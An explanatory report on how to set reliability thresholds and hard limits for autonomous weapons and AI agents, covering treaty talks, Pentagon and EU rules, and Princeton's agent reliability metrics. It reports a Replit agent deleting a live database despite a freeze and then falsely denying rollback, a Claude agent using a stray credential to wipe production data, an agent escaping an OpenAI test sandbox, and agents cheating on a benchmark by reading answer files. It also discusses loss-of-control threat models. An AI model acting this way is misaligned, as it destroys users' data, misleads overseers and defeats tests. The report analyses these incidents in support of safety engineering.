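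The Review Conference in November 2026 left the standard open. The treaty's parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reported. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The Red Cross, which wants outright bans on unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, regretted the outcome.

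Governments that favour flexibility want different things. In 2025 Australia, Brazil, Germany and others supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The phrase requires control but lets the degree depend on context. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the forms and methods. Türkiye joined the consensus on the final report on the understanding that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard.

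### The Pentagon's directive

The American position comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

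The directive is much more detailed about testing. Developers must test a weapon realistically enough to give "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input, which serves as a safe state. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys.

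Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. This clarification is sensible because a weapon that never fires would meet any limit on wrongful attacks, but someone still has to decide which level is acceptable.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three senior officials before the armed forces start using them. By the second review, the officials must verify that the operators' training and the controls are adequate, that tests have assessed reliability under realistic conditions, and that a monitoring regime will detect changes in the environment, data and use. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially,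 the weapon needs a new review. Some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles don't need the senior review.

The directive also makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, though it does not set those thresholds itself. The Pentagon thus opposes fixed thresholds in international law while its own policy anticipates them. The two positions are compatible, because a department can revise its own figures, keep them secret and vary them between weapons, which it could not do with a figure in a treaty. But the directive undercuts any claim that nobody could usefully set a minimum for autonomy in weapons.

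In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (formerly Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September, the day before the UN group adopted its report. The Pentagon's directives website carries the 2023 text, which suggests that no public update has replaced it.

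The memorandum requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. The memorandum also calls for standardised testing methods within 120 days, at suitable classification levels. Standard methods would make it easier to compare two weapons, but officials would still have to decide what result was good enough.

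### "Appropriate" levels in European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which excludes military uses, regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it.

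Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but it sets no minimum. Article 14 does contain one fixed number, which applies when a system identifies someone at a distance by their face or another physical feature. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

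The Act also requires developers to test a system against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit its purpose (Article 9), and to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use (Article 15). A company that sells software for screening job applicants therefore has to choose a pass mark before it sees the results. An inspector can ask for the figure and the reasons behind it, but the company can still choose a low pass mark.

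European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the details. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the standards were not ready. Without standards, companies have little more than their own reading of "appropriate" to rely on.

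### Anthropic and the Pentagon

All these texts leave a judgement to somebody, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disputed who that should be. That February, Anthropic stated that frontier AI was "not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon resisted the restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use". On that view, the law and the chain of command set the limits on a weapon, not the supplier's opinion of its own product.

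The June memorandum made this general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum bases public trust in the military on an unbroken chain of command and accountability that begins with the democratic process. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it.

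The government has a good argument about predictability, since a commander cannot foresee what a weapon will do if its supplier can change or disable the software during an operation. But the supplier may know more about how the model fails, while the commander knows more about the terrain, the enemy and the mission. Roff and Moyes wanted the user to understand both the technology and the context. A rule that gives the whole decision to the government or the supplier does not by itself ensure that anyone understands both.

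Neither side publicly named a measurement that would settle the matter. "Not reliable enough" implies that some level would be enough, but Anthropic's statement gives no error rate, and the government's memorandum doesn't specify the "level of performance" that a robust system must maintain. To test their disagreement, they would have had to agree on a measure, such as the rate of wrongful attacks in a named setting with jamming and decoys, and on the highest rate they would accept.

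The courts have ruled on other grounds. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

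### Can anyone audit "appropriate"?

Critics of the flexible standard object that nobody can check whether a level of judgement was appropriate. An auditor can compare a wrongful-attack rate with a limit, but the word "appropriate" sets no such limit. In March 2026 American diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This standard would be even harder to check, because good faith depends partly on what a person was thinking.

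The Lieber Institute analysis uses Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to generate tens of thousands of potential human targets, as an example of the danger. A person formally judged each strike, but operators often spent only about 20 seconds on each target before authorising it, and the system reportedly had an error rate of 10%. The analysis acknowledges that Israel's systems and rules differed from those in American doctrine, but concludes that the flexible standard still risks becoming "more formal than substantive" without safeguards such as minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

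Defenders reply that duties to review and test weapons give the word its meaning. An investigator can establish whether the tests under Directive 3000.09 included jamming, whether the operators had training, and whether a new algorithm went through a new review. The UN group's December draft similarly asks states to review the legality of new weapons and significant modifications, and to test how the weapons perform in realistic simulations. Under these duties, an official who approved an untested weapon could not defend the decision as an exercise of judgement.

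When the officials have followed every step, the file will show that three people considered the weapon reliable enough, but an auditor who disagrees has no standard in the directive to cite. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which recalls the Space Shuttle's waivers. Legal reviews vary between countries. Ukraine's delegate told the UN group that some states that the treaty requires to review new weapons have no review procedure, while some states outside the treaty have effective ones. Under the December draft, states could choose whether to share their review practices.

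Vague standards can work well in other areas of law. Courts have applied the standard of a careful and competent driver to so many collisions that motorists know roughly what it requires. But few decisions about autonomous weapons are likely to reach a court, and governments keep many of the details secret, so "appropriate" may not acquire a settled meaning in the same way.

Recording the judgement in advance would help, as the EU's rule on predefined thresholds does. The refund agent's manager could write in November that 95% accuracy is enough for claims under $100, because customers can appeal within a week and a clerk reads every appeal. In January, the shop's owner could check whether the agent had reached 95% and whether the clerk was reading every appeal. If the manager had written only that the agent would have appropriate supervision, the owner would have nothing to check.

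## The case for limits that hold however reliable the system is

Thresholds and judgement in context both depend on someone's estimate of how a system will behave. The manager who wrote down 95% in November could have misjudged the refund agent, and three officials could have misjudged a weapon they approved after realistic tests. Some engineers want limits that hold even when the estimate is wrong. They would restrict what a system can reach and make sure people can undo what it does. The ICRC and other campaigners for a weapons treaty argue on moral and legal grounds that people may not delegate certain decisions to a machine, even one that decides well.

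### What a system can reach and what people can undo

The caps on the refund agent's payments are a limit of this kind, because they hold even if the agent gets every claim wrong.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, explains why an agent needs such limits more than a clerk does. A clerk who knowingly pays a false claim may lose the job, and knows this before paying. The agent has no job to lose. The shop can retrain it or switch it off, but only after the money has gone, and the consequences fall on the people around it. Legal liability reaches the agent only through the shop's managers, so something still has to block the bad payment when the agent attempts it. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends ordinary reliability engineering for this. Four of the recommended controls would look like this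 in the shop:

| Limit | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can pay refunds but cannot edit customer accounts |
| Staging | The agent tries out a new returns policy on copies of old claims |
| Reversible actions | The agent pays by card refund, which the shop can recall until the evening |
| Independent approval | A clerk approves every bank transfer |

The argument applies even if machines do their work as well as people. DeBardeleben describes an agent asked to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that revealed the fault, but either change would hide evidence that the scientists needed. Because an agent like this could score very well on completed runs, DeBardeleben would base trust on what a system can change and how hard the change is to undo. A weaker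 model that can only submit work to a staging queue may be safer than a stronger one with direct access to the machine.

Low error rates are little comfort when a mistake is permanent. Suppose the refund agent is able to delete the shop's order records, and does so by mistake once in a million claims. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, give the probability of at least one such loss in N actions as

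1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance of a loss in each action and the mistakes are independent. At 10,000 claims a day, the shop has a 1% chance of losing its records on any given day and a 97% chance over a year. To bring the yearly figure down to 1%, its engineers would have to cut the error rate to about one in 360 million. They could also just remove the permission to delete records, which the agent doesn't need for paying refunds.

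Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give similar advice for different reasons in their *Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They are concerned with disasters on a national scale or worse. They think a framework based on a model's capabilities and tendencies would be ideal in principle, but that policymakers could not use one today. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would allow a system to escape human control, at what level each becomes dangerous, and how several moderate capabilities might combine.

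They therefore focus on three things that people can decide without settling those questions. The first is the deployment context, or the task and its setting. A military system that transliterates archive documents poses less risk than one that helps to select targets. The second is affordances, the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. The third is permissions, which determine what the system may do with its affordances. An agent with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish any. Stix and colleagues would have the deployer ask whether the task requires each affordance and list all the actions it would make possible.

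The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses nearly the same scheme. It lists criticality (how important the connected systems are), access and permissions as the features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control. For instance, an agent that can use cloud computing services has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The overlap is only weak evidence that the scheme is right, because Stix was among the report's writers. The report makes no policy recommendations.

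### The Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. Although he had ordered a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then falsely told him that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data manually.

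SaaStr, Lemkin's business community, counted eleven warnings in capital letters to the agent. But the freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and nothing in the platform enforced it. Replit used one database for both development and live data, and the agent could change it directly.

Permission limits would have prevented the deletion no matter how the agent interpreted its instructions. If the databases had been separate and the agent confined to the development copy, it could not have reached the live records. Read-only access to the live database would also have worked, as would a rule enforced by the database that a person must confirm any deletion. Better backups would only have reduced the damage.

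Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company separated the databases, improved its rollback tools and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan changes but not make them. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now read the live database through a copy but cannot change it. That protects the records from deletion but not from disclosure, since an agent that can read customers' details may still put them in the wrong email. The refund agent would need a separate limit on which details it can read.

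### When the limits fail

In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, even though the company had a separate staging environment and backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command erased the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. A report listed by the AI Incident Database adds that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found and used a credential that also worked on the live system.

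In the earlier formula for harmful errors, N × p × (1 − c), a working permission limit is like a reviewer who catches every attempt, so c is 1. For any attempt that uses a forgotten credential, c is zero until somebody finds the credential. The engineering argument therefore still depends on reliability, but it moves much of that requirement from the agent to the barrier around it.

Relying on a fixed limit is usually worthwhile because the limit is easier to test than the system's behavior. A tester can try every command that a read-only account should refuse, but can't try every message a customer might send. The test has to cover the whole setup, including stray credentials and backups that can be deleted by the same command as the original. DeBardeleben recommends trying risky changes on a deployment to see whether the controls work, and checking that rollback still works under stress.

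A system's capabilities also affect how strong its barriers must be. DeBardeleben reports that in July 2026 an agent in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, then compromised the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had instructed the agent to attempt advanced attacks and had weakened its refusals, so this was far from an ordinary deployment. Even so, a company needs some estimate of a system's ability to get past barriers before choosing them. Stix and colleagues accept that much more advanced systems might get around their limits or persuade people to relax them.

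Tight limits also remove some of the benefit. If clerks had to approve all 10,000 refund claims at a minute each, the shop would need about 21 clerks on eight-hour shifts. If they approved only the 200 claims that require an irreversible bank transfer, one clerk could finish in three and a half hours. But some tasks can't be restricted with so little loss. For example, an agent that repairs live databases during an outage has to be able to change them.

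The pressure to relax limits will probably grow as systems improve, because the same restriction prevents more useful work when an agent is more capable. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push deployers to grant systems broader permissions and use them in more sensitive settings. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Even after losing its database, SaaStr recommended a threshold rule, under which agents start with minimal permissions and earn wider access by demonstrating reliability.

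### Weapons that target people

Stix and colleagues make an exception for direct control of nuclear weapons, which they would refuse to give an AI system however reliable it had proved and whatever the benefits and safeguards. The ICRC wants a permanent prohibition that covers many more weapons.

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments for two separate bans, which it explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Both concern weapons that strike when their sensors detect a match with a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates such a weapon doesn't choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike.

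The first ban covers unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Users must be able to predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". This is a predictability threshold, though not a numerical one. A manufacturer could make a prohibited weapon lawful by making its behaviour easier to predict, and a commander could do the same by using it in a simpler setting. The ICRC thinks weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, are likely to fail the test.

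The second ban covers weapons that target people, and no test result could exempt a weapon from it. In August 2026, when the UN draft lacked such a ban, the ICRC proposed wording that would apply "in all circumstances". It would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people.

Some of the reasons for this ban depend on what machines can do. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound gains legal protection within seconds. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender, and governments disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one raising it to fire. The ICRC argues that nobody can reduce these judgements to numerical values in a target profile. This argument is partly a prediction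 about technology, and a system that recognised surrender better than soldiers do would weaken it.

Other reasons for limits would apply even to a highly reliable system. The ICRC fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire autonomous weapons that target people, and that police forces would use them. Greater reliability would make this worse, since a more accurate weapon is more useful to a murderer. The moral objection doesn't depend on accuracy either. The ICRC (2022) cited "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" alongside the law. In JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), one of its experts objects that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

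Stop Killer Robots agrees in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that governments must prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It also worries that the UN talks have focused so much on compliance with existing law that they risk playing down the wider importance of meaningful human control. In its view, a lawful strike could still be wrong if no person exercised that control. In November it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) in calling for a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

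Landmines are the closest precedent. An anti-personnel mine is predictable in that it explodes when somebody steps on it, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who that will be. In 1996 governments agreed on fencing, monitoring and time limits for mines. The next year most of them decided these precautions were not enough and banned mines that a person triggers, while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. The precedent supports a distinction between people and objects as targets. It gives less support to a ban that ignores reliability, because future weapons might be able to distinguish a soldier from a child, which mines cannot do.

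### If the weapon harms fewer civilians

Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 10 civilians in every 1,000 attacks and an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill four. On these invented figures, a ban would lead to six more civilian deaths per 1,000 attacks, and its supporters have to explain why it is still right.

The ICRC points out that governments have also banned weapons that armies could sometimes use lawfully, after weighing their military value against humanitarian, ethical and other risks. Such a ban would therefore have precedent, but governments would still have to weigh the six lives.

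A better reply is that the weapon may lead to more attacks. If a cheap weapon that puts no soldiers at risk led an army to attack three times as often, it would kill 12 civilians where soldiers had killed 10, even though it would kill fewer per attack. But nobody can know in advance how much more often an army would attack, and a government could try to limit the number of attacks instead of banning the weapon.

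The strongest reply is that an army can benefit from a machine's more accurate target recognition without letting it start an attack. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes tools that help people to decide. A person could choose each target while the machine blocked any strike on someone it recognised as a civilian. A civilian would then die by mistake only if the person and the machine were both wrong. This arrangement needs time and a working link to the person, so it would not help when the enemy jams the link or an attack leaves only seconds to respond. In those cases, anyone who defends the ban on moral grounds alone has to accept that more civilians may die because of it.

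## Can robustness and predictability be measured well enough to set a threshold?

Setting a threshold requires a measure that captures robustness or predictability and enough tests to trust the result. Before anyone can compare soldiers who wrongly kill 10 civilians in 1,000 attacks with a weapon that kills four, someone has to measure the weapon's rate. The shop likewise has to measure its refund agent's performance before it can hold the agent to 98%. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton have made a detailed attempt to choose such measures for AI agents. How many tests are enough is an older question, and for rare failures the number is discouragingly large.

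### How the Princeton team tested agents

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran as an agent on two standard benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and people typically answer more than 90% of such questions correctly. τ-bench is the simulated customer-service desk, in this case for an airline, and the agent solves a task only if it leaves the booking database in the right state.

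Every agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers.

The researchers then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction in five ways, with the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users write. In a separate test, they injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into the agent's tool calls at a rate of 20%. In another, they renamed the tools' fields and changed their formats, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

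### The formulas

Outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. The score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × the sum, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)²

A task the agent solves half the time scores 0, the lowest possible value. A task it solves in 90% of runs scores 0.8², or 0.64. A task it always fails scores 1, because the agent gives the same result every time.

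Five runs are too few to measure an agent's consistency on one task reliably. If the agent solves a task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding in all five and looking perfectly consistent.

The formula also gives inconsistent agents too high a score when there are few runs. With K runs, the measured score exceeds the true one by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. A task that the agent completes half the time should score 0 but averages 0.2 over five runs, and the 90% task averages 0.71 instead of 0.64. A rule requiring a consistency of 0.8 would have to specify the number of runs or correct for it, since a developer could otherwise raise the score by doing fewer runs.

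Robustness is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% when the instructions are rephrased scores 0.9 for robustness (72/80), while an agent that solves 20% both times scores 1. A minimum for robustness therefore makes sense only alongside a minimum for accuracy.

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the tasks by the agent's stated confidence. For each group, they calculated the gap between the average confidence and the share of tasks the agent got right. They then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtracted the result from 1. If the refund agent reports 95% confidence on every claim and is right on 70% of them, the gap is 0.25 and the score is 0.75.

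The Brier score works on single tasks. If c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)²

Statisticians usually leave out the "1 −", so a lower score is better. A success at 95% confidence adds an error of 0.0025, while a failure at 95% adds 0.9025. The team uses this score as its overall measure of predictability because it rewards an agent both for calibration and for telling its successes from its failures.

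The Brier score is a weak threshold, though, because an agent can score well without being able to flag its own errors. The agent that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.91. The best of the 15 agents the team tested averages only 0.84 across the two benchmarks.

The team's measure of discrimination detects such an agent. It compares every success with every failure and gives the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident in the success. A score of 1 means the agent always was, and guessing gives about 0.5.

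### What improved and what did not

The Princeton University team's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives each agent's average across the two benchmarks. Calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93. Compliance, the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of its rules, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity, ranges from 0.67 to 0.99. The researchers found that both had improved noticeably in recent models.

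Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 and has improved little. The least accurate agent, which solved 16.7% of its tasks, has the fifth-highest consistency score because it fails consistently. Smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more from run to run. Agents also tend to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

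Two OpenAI models released about four months apart show how uneven progress is. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.872 | 1.000 |
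| Robustness to faults | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |

Between these two models, accuracy rose by 19 points and consistency by 0.034. A single task could account for that change in consistency, because the benchmark has only 26 tasks. If an agent goes from solving one of them three times in five to solving it every time, its consistency score rises by 0.037. Compliance fell slightly, against the general trend.

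Higher accuracy, rather than better predictability, could explain at least half of the jump in the Brier score. If each model had reported its own average success rate as its confidence on every task, GPT-5.2 would have scored 0.76 and GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.84. GPT-5.2 did worse than this uninformative baseline, and GPT-5.5 about equalled it. A regulator setting a minimum Brier score should measure it against that baseline.

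Scores also depend heavily on the task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, based on outcomes, actions and costs. A threshold of 0.8 would allow the model to do airline customer service but not web research. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but has stagnated on GAIA, where some of the most recent models do worse than their predecessors.

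According to the robustness results on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. When the instructions were merely rephrased, agents kept between 66% and 100%. But the fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test program retries each faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and then 70%. Only about 2% of calls would therefore end in a fault that the agent has to handle (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the shop's payment service fails more often than that, a score of 1.0 on this test isn't enough to tell whether the agent can cope.

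### Errors in the measurements themselves

The Princeton researchers have had to correct their measurements several times. For example, they dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench after another team found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the answer key. Measured calibration was better on the remaining 26, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

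Some agents could cheat on GAIA because the folder that held a task's files also held its correct answer. Agents also sometimes went straight to websites that published the answers. Missing software made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file. The team fixed these problems for the final version of its paper.

It also corrected the formula for outcome consistency. The original formula gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all end the same way, so four successes in five scored the same as three. *New Paper*, a companion essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the first version of the study, reported consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The present range is higher, partly because of the new formula and partly because of newer models and the repaired tests. If a regulator had required a consistency of 0.8 under the original formula, the correction would have made that requirement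 easier to meet without anyone deciding to relax it.

Some choices, such as how much weight to give each kind of error, have no correct answer. GPT-4o scores the severity of each agent's errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe scores from 6 to 8, which include exposing personal data, as "high" severity, but the harm formula counts them as "medium" and gives them half the weight of the worst errors. A shop that cares most about leaks might want to give them full weight.

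None of this discredits the study. The team published its methods in enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes, and four people independently found the error in the formula. The team also chose its metrics before running the experiments, so it could not afterwards pick metrics that suited its expectations.

The study's scope is a more serious limit on using its numbers elsewhere. It covers two benchmarks and uses one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A different scaffold could change the results. The researchers excluded deliberate attacks. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, so it had no results for models released in the second half of the year.

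The airline benchmark is also small. If its 26 tasks are a random sample of what customers ask for, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% has a margin of error of about 13 points. That is precise enough to show that the model should not run an airline's refunds alone, but not to distinguish an agent with a true accuracy of 90% from one with 80%.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the refund agent handles n test claims without an error. If it fails on a share p of all claims, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

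(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 clean claims, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 clean claims. A single error during the test raises the number to about 4,700.

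Applied to the requirements that came up earlier, the rule gives very different workloads:

| Requirement | Highest failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent decides 98% of claims correctly | 1 in 50 | 150 claims |
| No reviewer, 10,000 claims a day, 20 errors allowed | 1 in 500 | 1,500 claims |
| No reviewer, 50,000 claims a day, 20 errors allowed | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 claims |
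| Autonomous weapon in the suburb | 1 in 250,000 | 750,000 civilian vehicles |
| Leaks of bank details, with a reviewer | 1 in 1 million | 3 million claims |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion flight hours |

The Princeton benchmarks are far too small for the stricter requirements. Even if an agent solved all 26 airline tasks, its failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 11%. With a perfect score on GAIA's 165 questions, the upper bound would be 1.8%. Repeating each task five times would not change this much, because repeated attempts at the same task provide little information about tasks outside the benchmark.

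In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern. Showing that an agent meets this standard would take 3,000 to 300,000 trials without an error. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. They also concede that extending their results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years.

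Showing that an agent falls short takes far fewer trials. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would fail twice or more in 100 trials less than 0.5% of the time, so a shop that sees two failures in its first 100 claims can stop testing. A strict threshold can therefore screen out weak systems long before anyone can prove that a strong one meets it.

### Driverless cars and aircraft software

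Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

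Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe through test driving alone before selling them. A large commercial fleet can cover the estimated 275 million miles much faster, but by then the cars are already in public use. The estimate also assumes that the cars stay the same throughout. If the developer changes the software partway through, the earlier miles are evidence about a different system.

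Testing is even less practical for aircraft software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, doing so would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Running 10,000 computers at once would still take 34 years.

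Engineers had hoped to avoid this by combining several programs. If three teams write the same control program separately, and each version fails once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Each team could confirm its own failure rate with about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can assume they do. Checking this would require measuring how often the programs fail together, which is the same one-in-a-billion event that was too rare to test.

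John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found evidence against independence in an experiment published in 1986. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

AI agents may be worse in this respect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a survey of how older engineering methods apply to AI, cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose the shop has a second copy of its agent check every refund. If the first copy errs on 1% of claims and the shop assumes the second will miss 1% of those errors, it might expect one bad refund in 10,000 claims. But if both copies misread the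 returns policy in the same way, the second will approve nearly all of the first's mistakes, and the true rate will be close to 1%.

### When failures come in clusters

Correlation also weakens the rule of three, which assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the shop takes 100 real claims and has a model rephrase each one in 30 ways, producing 3,000 test claims. If all 30 versions of a claim succeed or fail together, the shop has effectively run only 100 trials, and a test with no failures shows a failure rate below 3%, not 0.1%.

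In practice the versions will agree only partly. A standard approximation for n trials in groups of m is

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

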